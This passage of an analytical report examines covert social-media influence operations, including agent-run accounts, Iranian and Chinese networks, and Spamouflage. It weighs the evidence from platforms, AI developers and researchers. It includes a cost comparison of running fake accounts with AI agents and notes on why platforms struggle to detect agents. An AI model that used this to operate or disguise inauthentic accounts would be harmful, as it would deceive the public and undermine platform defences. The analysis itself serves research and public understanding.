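Meta, which removed most of the accounts, described the operation as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms. That description would apply whether or not IntelEye was doing research. Sellek, however, said that the firm bought its accounts. Meta may have meant that the firm gave them false identities, or it may not have distinguished between creating accounts and buying them. The public evidence is stronger for the claim that agents ran about 1,000 accounts than for any explanation of the operation's purpose.

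### How much labour agents save

A worked example with simple, assumed figures can show roughly how much an operator would save by using agents instead of people.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 working accounts, about as many as IntelEye, and wants each to post 10 comments a day, for a total of 10,000. If a person needs two minutes to find a post, write a comment and switch to the next account, the day's work takes about 333 hours. That requires 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At $5 an hour, their wages come to about $1,670 a day.

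Companies that rent out access to open-weight models usually charge for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Prices differ between models and change quickly, so the example uses an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

If ordinary software finds the post and the model only drafts the comment, 2,000 tokens may be enough for each one. The day's 10,000 comments would then use 20 million tokens and cost $20. An agent that navigates the website itself needs far more tokens, because the model has to reread the page after nearly every click. At 50,000 tokens per comment, the same comments would cost $500.

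| Who does the work | Daily cost of 10,000 comments |
|---|---|
| People | $1,670 |
| A model that drafts, with software that posts | $20 |
| Agents | $500 |

On these assumptions, agents cost less than a third as much as people, but 25 times as much as simpler automation. For the extra $480, the operator gets accounts that can adapt to changes, such as the council moving its meeting. An operator who only wants comments under its own posts, like the Israeli network Meta reported, has little reason to pay more. If each comment took more than about 167,000 tokens, people earning $5 an hour would be cheaper than agents. If the price of tokens fell to 20 cents a million, the agents would cost $100.

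Supervision would add around $140 a day to the operator's costs. Checking all 10,000 comments at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, so the operator would still need to employ three or four people. Checking one comment in ten would take less than three hours.

Replacing lost accounts could cost more than the supervision. Suppose the platforms close 50 of the 1,000 accounts every day, and only one bought account in ten works, as IntelEye found. The operator would then have to buy 500 accounts a day. At 50 cents each, that costs $250, half as much as the computing. A team of human posters would have the same expense if it lost accounts at the same rate.

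### The Iranian network aimed at Americans

AI agents save much less labor when the network is small. With 35 accounts instead of 1,000, the same routine takes less than 12 hours of human work a day, which two people could manage. This is relevant to the Iranian campaign in the Times report, because Meta seems to have removed the same operation a few weeks earlier, and it had just 35 accounts on Meta's platforms.

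In its August report, Meta describes 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and addressed Americans. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and used these personas to manage meme accounts. They also tagged real journalists and politicians, posted about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and criticized Republicans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

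The accounts that Meta removed were very probably the Iranian campaign the Times reported, or the part of it on Facebook and Instagram. The campaign, as Moneycontrol summarises it, closely matches those accounts, including the memes and the tagging of journalists and politicians. The dates also fit, since Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026. The OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, had already rounded Meta's follower count to "nearly 80,000". Two separate Iranian operations could share a style, but they would be very unlikely to have the same follower count as well.

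Meta says that some of this network's content was AI-generated, but does not describe the network as agent-run. Axios, in *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, found the number of followers more notable than the tactics, which it judged not especially novel. The operators also sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets to propose collaborations, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these attempts succeeded. Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited".

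Meta may not have mentioned agents because it could not detect them. It can observe what an account does but not the program running on the operator's own machine, and an agent that clicks through Instagram may look much like a person doing so. US officials may have had other sources, such as intercepted messages or access to the operators' computers. Meta told Axios that it had shared information about the network with US law enforcement, so officials could have combined its findings with their own.

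However, Meta described automation in the Israeli network in some detail in the same report, and it would probably have mentioned similar signs in the Iranian network if it had found them. The Iranian operators also had little need for agents because they ran so few accounts. They may have used agents for part of the work, such as making memes or writing replies, while people did the rest. In that case, calling the campaign "agent-run" would be an exaggeration.

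If Iran's campaign had so few accounts, it is also unclear what the "hundreds of agents" in the Times report were doing. Most of them may have run IntelEye's roughly 1,000 working accounts, or the Iranian campaign may have had many more accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta's figures would not include. Several agents could also have shared the work on one account, with one writing and another choosing pictures.

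For Iran, an independent source confirms that the accounts existed, where they came from and what they posted, but not that AI agents ran them.

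## What other evidence is there of the Chinese campaign?

Meta, X, Anthropic, OpenAI and the contractor Two Six Technologies published findings in 2026 about covert accounts or the misuse of AI. None of their main reports describes a Chinese network run by AI agents, but some of the findings make such a campaign more plausible. OpenAI learned of covert Chinese operations that used Chinese models on local machines, and X found a very large Chinese bot farm. However, the operations OpenAI described employed hundreds of people, and X has released no evidence that agents ran the bot farm's accounts.

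The lack of a matching case is only weak evidence against the Times report, because each of these organisations can see only part of an influence operation. A platform sees accounts, an AI developer sees requests to its own models, and outside researchers mostly have to rely on public posts.

### Facebook and Instagram

The Times named four platforms for the campaigns as a group, and Meta owns two of them. None of the influence networks in Meta's August report originated in China. They originated in Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Meta did act against two China-based companies that specialised in intercepting network traffic, but it discusses them under surveillance.

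One passage resembles what US officials told the Times. Meta wrote that "perhaps the most technically significant development" it had observed was operators experimenting with tools that automate both producing and distributing AI-generated content. It disrupted several networks that did this, but its only example is the Israeli for-hire operation with the automated commenters. Meta doesn't say where the other networks came from, so its investigators may have seen something like the Chinese campaign, but nothing in the passage links them to China.

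A half-year without a Chinese case is also normal. Meta has counted 14 networks from China since it began publishing such cases in 2017, compared with 53 from Russia and 41 from Iran. Fourteen in about nine years is roughly 0.8 per half-year. If Chinese cases turned up at random at that rate, Meta would have none to report in about 46% of half-years.

The August report also seems to omit at least one network from the Times story. IntelEye's accounts commented on Israeli politics, but the only Israeli network in the report addressed audiences in eight other countries. Meta may have removed IntelEye's accounts too late for the report, which mainly covers the first half of 2026, or decided not to include them. Either explanation could also apply to Chinese accounts that were active "in recent months".

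Meta could have removed the Chinese accounts without knowing they were Chinese. If an operator had used agents to open fifty Instagram accounts, and Meta's automated systems had closed them all within a day, investigators would have had little reason to find out who was behind them.

### Evidence from AI developers

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Four China-based cases appear in its chapter on surveillance instead.

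One of those four included plans for fake accounts. An operator who worked in Chinese used Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria and recruit informants among them. The same operator planned a campaign against Uyghur diaspora journalists, especially those at the Uyghur Post, that would have combined mass complaints to platforms with amplification by a bot network. Claude refused to generate fake personas on a large scale, and Anthropic does not report that the bots posted. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The case is evidence that a probable state contractor wanted a bot network, which is much less than the Times's sources claimed.

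Two of the other cases are better evidence of automation. In one, a probable government contractor had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings, with little human intervention. In the other, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. People who can automate a browser to read posts every day have much of the skill needed to make it write them. A Chinese experiment with agent-run accounts is therefore easy to believe, although Anthropic does not report that either group ran any.

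Anthropic's report also shows that content alone can be misleading evidence of a Chinese operation. Anthropic traced a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse" to a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation to clients. The site republished articles from the Chinese state media outlets Xinhua and CGTN, and from Russian state media, without attribution. A researcher who saw only the Chinese articles might have suspected Beijing.

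Anthropic can't see what an operation does after it goes live. It would probably have missed the campaign in the Times report altogether, because operators who run an open-weight model on their own server send no requests to Claude.

Anthropic can still learn about such a system if someone uses Claude to build it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design software for a national phone surveillance platform, which the country's intelligence service then ran with AI models on its own machines. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the finished platform.

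OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations. Those operations used locally deployed AI models, "especially Chinese ones". This is the closest independent support for the claim that Chinese state operators run influence activity on open-weight models, since models that can be installed locally are usually open-weight. But the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so they do not support the claim of limited human involvement.

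OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on groups that use their models, which biases the public record. If ten Chinese groups ran covert accounts, and four used ChatGPT or Claude while six used only local models, the companies could describe at most four. The record would leave out the six most like the group in the Times report. Chinese operators also have a reason to choose local models, because OpenAI does not allow access from China, so users there have to disguise their location.

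### X's Chinese bot farm

On 27 August 2026, three weeks before the Times report, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X thought "could manipulate a legitimate debate". According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, these accounts argued that AI data centres raise household electricity prices, strain the grid and make ordinary families subsidise wealthy companies. Some posts included cartoons of data centre operators getting rich while consumers paid the bill.

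TechRadar notes that X did not describe the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Some coverage nevertheless assumed that the posts had an effect. According to TechRadar's own headline, the accounts posted to "thousands of followers", but its article does not support that figure. The Axios article *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) more cautiously describes an attempt by roughly 200 accounts to influence Americans.

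Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched for the posts on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published, and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. He called the episode a "non-story" and said that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

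Linvill's last statement goes further than the evidence. Zero engagement does not prove that nobody saw the accounts, because people scroll past many posts without liking or answering them. His 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200, and his search could have missed accounts that used other hashtags. Still, an account that is suspended after two or three posts has almost no chance to build an audience. By Stan's count, X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views.

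The posts did not depend on false claims. Several linked to local news about an auction in which power plants bid to be available in a future year to PJM, an American grid operator. The price had reached its permitted maximum, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and the auction still fell short of PJM's reliability target. The posts misled readers about who was worried by these results.

### Who ran the data centre accounts?

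X probably rediscovered a network that OpenAI had exposed almost three months earlier. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes Chinese users who asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted the comics on X under the hashtag "capacityauction". The hashtag is unusual enough to suggest a connection, and TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) reports that at least two of the images X published had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

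OpenAI judged that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. This attribution is more specific than X's "suspected Chinese", but it covers only the accounts that posted about data centres. The rest of the bot farm could belong to the same company, to a seller of fake accounts with several customers, or to someone else.

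Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that an OpenAI official told reporters this was apparently the first China-linked operation the company had seen use its models to interfere in the data centre debate. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator who created the Breakout Scale, stressed that the operation had not started the debate. A Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cites found that 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them.

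OpenAI and X have an interest in how the public sees this subject, or "skin in the game", as Renée DiResta puts it in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. She argues that outside researchers should examine the data, and worries that politicians will describe 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. The companies' conflict of interest is a reason to check their claims. However, Linvill recovered some of the posts from an independent archive, which is evidence that the accounts existed.

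### Is the bot farm part of the campaign in the Times report?

Neither X's announcement, as reported, nor the summaries of the Times article connect the two stories, and the known details differ on the most important point, the role of AI. The stories may seem connected because they appeared three weeks apart, both concern automated Chinese accounts, and X is one of the platforms in the Times report.

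| | Data centre accounts | Chinese campaign in the Times report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably a private company with provincial government clients | State-backed, not named |
| AI model | ChatGPT | Open-weight models |
| Work done by AI | Comments, cartoons and code | Running accounts as agents |
| Platform | X and others | Not specified |
| Message | Data centres raise electricity bills | Not specified |
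| Period | January 2026, for the posts Linvill found | "In recent months" |
| Number of accounts | About 200 | Not specified |

After OpenAI banned the operators, they could have switched to agents and open-weight models. They already wanted to automate their logins, and losing ChatGPT would have given them a reason to find a replacement. But this is speculation, and Chinese companies with government clients are too common among such operators for that description to identify a particular one.

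Nor do X's 200 accounts match the "hundreds of agents" in the Times report, which is a total for all the campaigns.

OpenAI applied a stricter standard in another case from June. It found that an account in one Chinese network had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. OpenAI decided this wasn't enough to establish a connection between the two, although it thought the overlap reinforced the impression of linked activity on X. No images from the Chinese campaign in the Times report have been published for a similar comparison.

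X has not described what the other 199,800 accounts in the bot farm posted or how their operators controlled them. AI agents could have run some of them, but the accounts could also have been unused ones held in reserve or ordinary spam.

### Three years of accounts on X

Two Six Technologies tried to measure more broadly how Chinese operators behave on X. Its study, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, found that operators reuse old accounts instead of having agents create new ones.

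The researchers looked for accounts that shared pro-China or pro-Russia content, were not openly affiliated with either government, and either showed signs of automated posting or pretended to belong to someone other than their real operator. The team combined expert judgement with machine learning models to find these accounts in data from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The models had an average precision of 86%, meaning that about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged did not meet the definition. Their average recall was 83%, meaning that they missed about 17 of every 100 accounts that did meet it.

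For each country, the study found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts a year, with no major increase over the three years. The accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024. Pro-China accounts used more English and less Chinese, doubled the share of their original posts that had images, and posted more slowly. The typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts.

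The finding that operators do not widely use agents to create accounts appears to be inferred from these totals. If agents had opened accounts in bulk and the accounts had survived, the total should have grown. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skill to use agents this way, or that X may block them well enough.

The study's conclusion about creating accounts is compatible with the Times report's central claim that agents ran them. An operator can give an agent control of a five-year-old account, much as IntelEye did with the accounts it bought. Slower, more human-like posting could equally come from such an agent, a careful employee or a simple program with random delays.

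A small experiment would also not show up in these figures. If Chinese operators had given 300 accounts to agents, those would be 3% to 6% of the pro-China accounts that Two Six found in a year. That is less than the models' error rate, and far less than the variation between 5,000 and 11,000.

The method also excludes accounts that never mention China or Russia, and short-lived accounts made to spread a single story. The data centre accounts fall into both groups, because they wrote about American electricity bills and disappeared after two or three posts. Two Six's models would probably have missed these accounts, the best documented Chinese ones of 2026. The exclusions also help explain why X found 200,000 accounts, at least 18 times as many as Two Six counted in any year. Two Six counts only accounts that persist, while X can also count those it suspends on their first day.

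The study does weaken the broader claim that Chinese operators in general had switched to agents by 2026. Agents make it easier to post more and run more accounts, yet the persistent pro-China accounts on X posted less, and their number did not clearly rise. Some operators may have used agents to improve quality instead, but if most had adopted them, volume would probably have risen somewhat.

Two Six does not attribute any of the accounts to the Chinese government. It deliberately included a broad range of pro-China actors, whether or not they had official orders, and its published summary does not list the accounts. Its results therefore describe Chinese-aligned activity on X as a whole and cannot confirm or rule out a single state-backed group.

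### Disclosures before the midterm elections

OpenAI published further cases shortly before and after the Times report. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) concerns a supposed think tank in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026), published less than four weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation but no Chinese one.

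The Russian operation in the October report relied heavily on people. It set up a fake research organisation in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the organisation published seems to have been the staff's own research, not AI-generated text. Covert operators therefore still had work for people that agents could not easily do, such as research on the ground.

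A campaign that ran entirely on open-weight models would not have appeared in the October report, so the report can't be used to determine whether Chinese agents were active before the midterms. A platform could better settle the question because it has the accounts' posts and login records, regardless of which model wrote the posts.

On 26 October 2022, Twitter, now X, gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the upcoming midterms. Three of the networks were linked to China and three to Iran. Six days later, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta then worked, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. In August 2026, by contrast, X published a few screenshots, and Linvill had to start from a hashtag in one of them.

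## How did earlier Chinese influence operations work?

Earlier Chinese influence operations relied on people, many of them apparently working office shifts, who posted the same material from large numbers of fake accounts. The best documented is Spamouflage, a China-linked network that researchers have followed since 2019. For most of its history, it praised China's government, attacked the government's critics and reached very few real people. By 2024, some of its accounts were posing as American voters.

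### How researchers found Spamouflage

In August 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube removed accounts from an operation linked to the Chinese state. Twitter published more than 3.5 million of the operation's tweets. Researchers at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, noticed that several of the Twitter accounts kept linking to a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder. The channel mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire and critic of Beijing who lived in New York. The researchers searched for the channel's headlines on all three platforms and found a second, clumsier network spreading the same videos.

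Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, describe accounts that mixed a few political posts with posts of cats, recipes, landscapes and TikTok clips. They interpreted the harmless posts as camouflage and named the network "Spamouflage", combining "spam" and "camouflage".

The operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of the accounts in a hurry, without deleting what the previous owners had posted. A YouTube channel in the name of "Michael Welsh" had more than 796,000 views, nearly all for episodes of the 1970s British sitcom *The Good Life*. The channel posted nothing for more than two years. Then, on 9 June 2019, it uploaded an appeal to the people of Hong Kong to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. That video got 45 views, while the sitcom episodes had averaged about 20,000. Four other accounts uploaded only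 the first two seconds of a Rumor Shredder video, probably because of a bug in the copying software.

In 2019, Graphika judged that the network's posts seemed designed to support the Chinese government, but it did not attribute the network to the government. It could not tell whether Rumor Shredder's operators or unaffiliated supporters controlled the accounts.

The network soon returned, opening new accounts and reviving dormant ones in early 2020 to post about Hong Kong, critics of the government and COVID-19 (Nimmo, François and colleagues, *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon*). That June it began publishing videos in English that attacked American policy and the Trump administration (Nimmo, François and colleagues, *Spamouflage Goes to America*, 2020). By early 2021, Graphika could measure some reach beyond the fake accounts for the first time. A few tweets had reached influencers with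 large followings, and a few dozen of the network's hundreds of YouTube videos had done well.

### Meta's takedown in 2023

In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts belonging to Spamouflage. *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the network across more than 50 platforms and forums, including Reddit, Pinterest, TikTok and a Nigerian discussion board. Meta began investigating after public reports that someone was targeting a human rights group in late 2022. It then followed repeated posts, odd headlines and shared mistakes from one cluster of accounts to the next.

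Nimmo told reporters that "it really is all one operation," according to Michigan Public (2023). He had helped discover Spamouflage at Graphika before he joined Meta, so the two companies' findings share an investigator. But they rest on different evidence, because Meta could see the internet connections behind the accounts and Graphika could not.

Those connections led to groups of operators in many parts of China. Each group was busy from mid-morning, stopped for lunch and supper, and finished with a burst of posts in the evening, Beijing time. This looks like an office schedule. Groups hundreds of miles apart also shared proxy servers, which made their connections appear to come from elsewhere, often the United States. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that someone was centrally supplying all the groups with internet access and instructions on what to post.

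Hundreds of accounts posted identical comments written in the first person. Some operators pasted in what looked like a serial number, which suggests that they were copying from a numbered list. An account typically posted each article five to ten times over a few days. This made the material hard to remove completely, since dozens of platforms would have had to act, but the operators may not have intended this. Meta suspected that they had a production quota to meet. If managers count posts, an employee can meet the quota by publishing one article ten times and has no reason to care whether anyone reads it.

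A quota would also explain the poor quality of the work. The operators bought Facebook Pages and often started using them without changing anything. One Page that had advertised lingerie in Chinese switched to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan. Posts about George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, called him "Freud". A cartoon attacking the human rights group Safeguard Defenders called it "Protection guard", probably because nobody had checked the machine translation. In September 2022, some accounts wrote about Nancy Pelosi's August visit to Taiwan as if it had not happened yet.

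The operators put more effort into promoting a claim that the United States was the source of COVID-19. They wrote a 66-page "research paper", made two videos about it, published an article citing the paper and the videos, and spread links to the article from accounts on at least seven platforms. However, the paper consistently misspelled the names of its main characters.

About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, but most of the Pages seem to have come with fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the operation was not trying to influence. The Instagram accounts, which did not come with fake followers, had about 870 followers between them. Meta found no substantial engagement from real communities on its services.

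As Facebook, Twitter and YouTube got better at blocking the network, its operators moved to smaller forums and then posted links to those forums on the large platforms. They also wrote in at least 15 languages, including Latin and Welsh. Latin posts have no obvious political purpose, so a quota may again be the best explanation.

### The case against 34 police officers

In April 2023, four months before Meta's announcement, US prosecutors described what they said was an office of this kind. They charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with running fake accounts to harass critics and spread propaganda. The officers worked in Beijing and belonged to the "912 Special Project Working Group", according to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. Lawfare reports that the two charges were conspiracy to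 transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment.

New members allegedly received a guide to opening and maintaining accounts. As summarised in SC Media's *DoJ*, the guide required members to install translation tools in their browsers, then translate and post articles from approved websites. They also had to check for and answer replies every day so that the accounts would not seem to be flooding the site. To pass as Americans, officers joined pop culture groups and Western religious groups.

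Headquarters chose the subjects. In May 2022 the group was told to use the second anniversary of Floyd's death to highlight police brutality and racism in the United States, according to a Bloomberg article about the complaint, carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). Under an earlier order, officers were to demand an investigation of American laboratories too if others insisted on pursuing the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a Chinese one. Prosecutors also describe a standing order to harass a well-known critic whose description closely matches Guo. One officer allegedly posted about him on Facebook 120 times.

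The FBI's affidavit allows a rough estimate of how much time officers had for each persona. Four to ten officers were on duty at any time, day and night. If they worked eight-hour shifts five days a week, that would take 17 to 42 people, which is consistent with the 34 defendants. The group allegedly created "thousands" of personas. If that means 2,000, and all of them were in use, each officer managed about 50 to 120 and had only four to ten minutes per shift for each one, including the time needed to translate articles and answer replies. In practice, many of the accounts were probably idle or already banned.

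The group rewarded officers who ran several personas without being caught. That is a more sensible incentive than a quota, but an account can also go undetected because nobody reads it. One account that had harassed a technology executive was still active when Bloomberg checked in April 2023, with no followers and almost no engagement.

Prosecutors and Meta may have been describing parts of the same operation, although prosecutors do not mention Spamouflage and Meta's report does not mention the 912 group. Both described police involvement, central instructions and posts about Floyd, COVID-19 and Guo. The overlap in subjects is weaker evidence than it seems, because any Chinese government propagandist in those years would have had reason to post about COVID-19 and Guo. Graphika's Jack Stubbs told Bloomberg that the activity in the complaint "closely resembles" other pro-Chinese influence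 operations. The Beijing office worked around the clock, while the clusters Meta identified were spread across the country and stopped for meals, but a network run from many places could include one office with a night shift.

### Accounts that posed as American voters

Spamouflage's interest in American politics grew over four years, according to Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024). In 2020 the network often criticised the US political system but rarely mentioned elections. Before the 2022 midterms it attacked both parties and their leaders by name. From mid-2023 it increasingly disparaged candidates, questioned whether elections were legitimate, and posted about divisive subjects such as guns, homelessness, drugs, race and the Israel-Hamas war.

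Spamouflage accounts had usually had little more than a generic name and picture, but in 2023 and 2024 some began posing as Americans or as campaigners concerned with the United States. Graphika identified 15 such accounts on X and one on TikTok. They used pictures of flags and soldiers, and at least five said outright that they were American voters, soldiers or people who loved the country. If the Justice Department is right, Chinese police had invented Americans much earlier, starting with "Stacey Altman" of Sparks, Nevada, in 2016.

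Some operators developed these characters carefully. One account, posing as an anti-war activist, stopped posting for three weeks in 2023 and then blamed the break on a "depression relapse." Another claimed to live in a state where abortion was legal and to worry about women elsewhere. *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network of fake social media users mimics Americans* (Klepper, 2024) quotes a less careful biography that read, "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump."

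Small mistakes still exposed the accounts. One posing as a journalism student with "no home in America" posted the Chinese for "water and electricity bill" twice in a row, then deleted it. The anti-war activist shared a link to an online community with a caption in Chinese, which X had probably generated because the operator was using the site in that language. Eleven of the community's 25 members were among the 15 accounts on Graphika's list.

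The accounts attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Graphika concluded that they aimed to discredit American politicians in general, not to help one candidate. This fits the view of US intelligence analysts, cited by Klepper, that Beijing saw little advantage in either side winning. They thought it cared more about particular issues, such as policy towards Taiwan, and about weakening confidence in American elections.

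Only one persona attracted a large audience. "Harlan" began as an army veteran in New York, became a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and ended as a 31-year-old influencer in Florida with a news brand called Harlan Report. One of its TikTok videos mocking Biden got 1.5 million views. Its videos mostly reused footage from real news outlets, with a short caption in capital letters across the top. Making them took very little English and no knowledge of American life, so the persona avoided the weaknesses that gave the other accounts away.

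Graphika linked Harlan to Spamouflage partly through a cartoon that the account had posted and later deleted. The cartoon attacked Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist and one of the network's usual targets. Harlan's profile picture, probably AI-generated, had also appeared in an earlier Spamouflage video.

These accounts were a small part of the network, most of which may have carried on as before. Graphika called their activity "just a fraction" of Spamouflage, and sixteen accounts are about 0.2% of the number Meta had removed from Facebook a year earlier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, had found four more accounts posing as Trump supporters in April 2024.

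### Networks that posed as local people

Other Chinese operators hired outsiders, who could do some of the work Spamouflage's staff did badly. In early 2023, Meta (2023) reported networks that had set up a front media company in the West, hired freelance writers around the world, offered to recruit protesters and co-opted an NGO in Africa. Meta had not seen these methods in Chinese operations before, but knew them from other countries' troll farms and marketing firms. According to Rappler, Meta removed five Chinese networks in 2023, more than from any other country.

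Two later networks, both far smaller than Spamouflage, targeted places closer to China. Meta disclosed one in May 2025 that targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, and another in March 2026 that targeted only Taiwan.

| | Spamouflage, August 2023 | Three-country network, May 2025 | Taiwan network, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 7,704 | 157 | 154 |
| Facebook Pages | 954 | 19 | 23 |
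| Instagram accounts | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Accounts following the Pages | 560,000, mostly fake | 7,800 | 93,000 |
| Spending on advertisements | At least $3,500 | None reported | About $15,000 |

The network disclosed in 2025 had a separate cluster of accounts for each country, and the accounts posed as locals. They posted in English, Burmese, Mandarin and Japanese, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Accounts aimed at Myanmar supported the military junta and criticised the resistance. Those aimed at Japan attacked the government and its military ties with the United States, and those aimed at Taiwan accused politicians and military leaders of corruption. The operators also ran an account farm to produce more fake accounts. Meta removed the network before it had built a real audience.

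The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania* reports that the network "resembled" earlier Chinese efforts. Meta went further and said it had found links to two Chinese networks that it exposed in September 2022 and February 2024. Those links suggest that some of the same people were involved, whereas similar methods alone could come from imitation.

The Taiwan network was active until late 2025, less than a year before the Times report. Its operators promoted Beijing's positions and criticised Taiwan's ruling party through Pages such as "Taiwan Gossip Net" and "New Generation Rebellion", which they claimed belonged to Taiwanese volunteers. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) notes that the operators wrote in traditional Chinese characters, as people in Taiwan do, and connected through Taiwanese proxy servers. They also had their own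 Android app.

The Pages invited people to send in anonymous complaints about public life in Taiwan. The network disclosed in 2025 had similarly run Pages that claimed to display anonymous submissions. Meta interprets this as a way to encourage discord or make the discussion look authentic. Real submissions could also have solved the operators' language problem by supplying local idiom and grievances. Meta does not report how many submissions were real.

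The $15,000 of advertising was more than four times what Meta traced to Spamouflage in 2023, although this network had only about a fortieth as many Pages. The operators paid mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. Meta thinks they did so to look legitimate, which is plausible for the Taiwanese currency but much less so for the yuan. The average Page had about 4,000 followers, compared with about 400 in the network from 2025. Meta did not report how many of these followers were real, or repeat its earlier assurance that it had acted before the network found an audience. This may have been the most successful of the three networks on Facebook, but the published figures are not enough to show that.

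People probably ran both networks largely by hand. For the one disclosed in 2025, Meta mentions AI use only for some profile photos. Jao (2026) writes in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that the Taiwan network "appears to have relied on manual coordination". Meta did not describe how the operators divided the work. It did describe AI use by Pakistani, Iranian and Russian networks in the same report, so it would probably have mentioned any obvious use by the Chinese one. Other Chinese operators were already using language models by then.

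### Which Chinese state bodies were involved?

Investigators have linked earlier influence operations to the Ministry of Public Security more firmly than to any other Chinese body. The evidence for the other operations is less specific about who ran them.

| Operation | Who was behind it, according to investigators | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 912 group | Ministry of Public Security | Criminal complaint by the Justice Department against 34 named officers |
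| Spamouflage, 2023 | "Individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" | Links found by Nimmo and colleagues |
| Spamouflage, 2024 | "Chinese state-linked actors" | High-confidence judgement by Graphika |
| Three-country network | Operators in China | Investigation by Meta |
| Taiwan network | Operators in China | Investigation by Meta |

The complaint is unusually specific. Prosecutors named the officers, published photographs of most of them, and said they had obtained the group's internal guide and its orders from headquarters. But these are still allegations, and a trial to test them is unlikely because US authorities believe all 34 defendants live in China, where an American court can't reach them. Wang Wenbin, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, rejected the accusation of transnational repression and said the United States was manipulating facts.

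At the same time, prosecutors announced charges against two officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The two officials are not among the 34 accused of running the fake accounts, so the charges are not evidence that the regulator ran a troll farm.

Meta's wording about Spamouflage is more cautious than the complaint's. "Individuals associated with" law enforcement could be serving officers, contractors or former employees, and the phrase does not establish that a ministry ordered the work. Graphika had "high confidence" that the actors had links to the state, which means it could fully corroborate information from several trusted sources. It did not identify which part of the state was involved. The press description of the 2026 campaign as "state-backed" is about as specific as Graphika's, but Graphika published examples of the accounts and posts behind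 its judgement.

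## How did Chinese operators use AI before the 2026 campaign?

Chinese operators first used AI to make pictures and voices, then to write comments and office documents, and by 2025 to help build software that controls accounts. In the cases that companies have documented, people still chose the targets, gave the instructions and apparently ran the accounts. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that would do much more by itself, but they are better evidence of what the company hoped to do than of what the system achieved.

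### Pictures, voices and newsreaders

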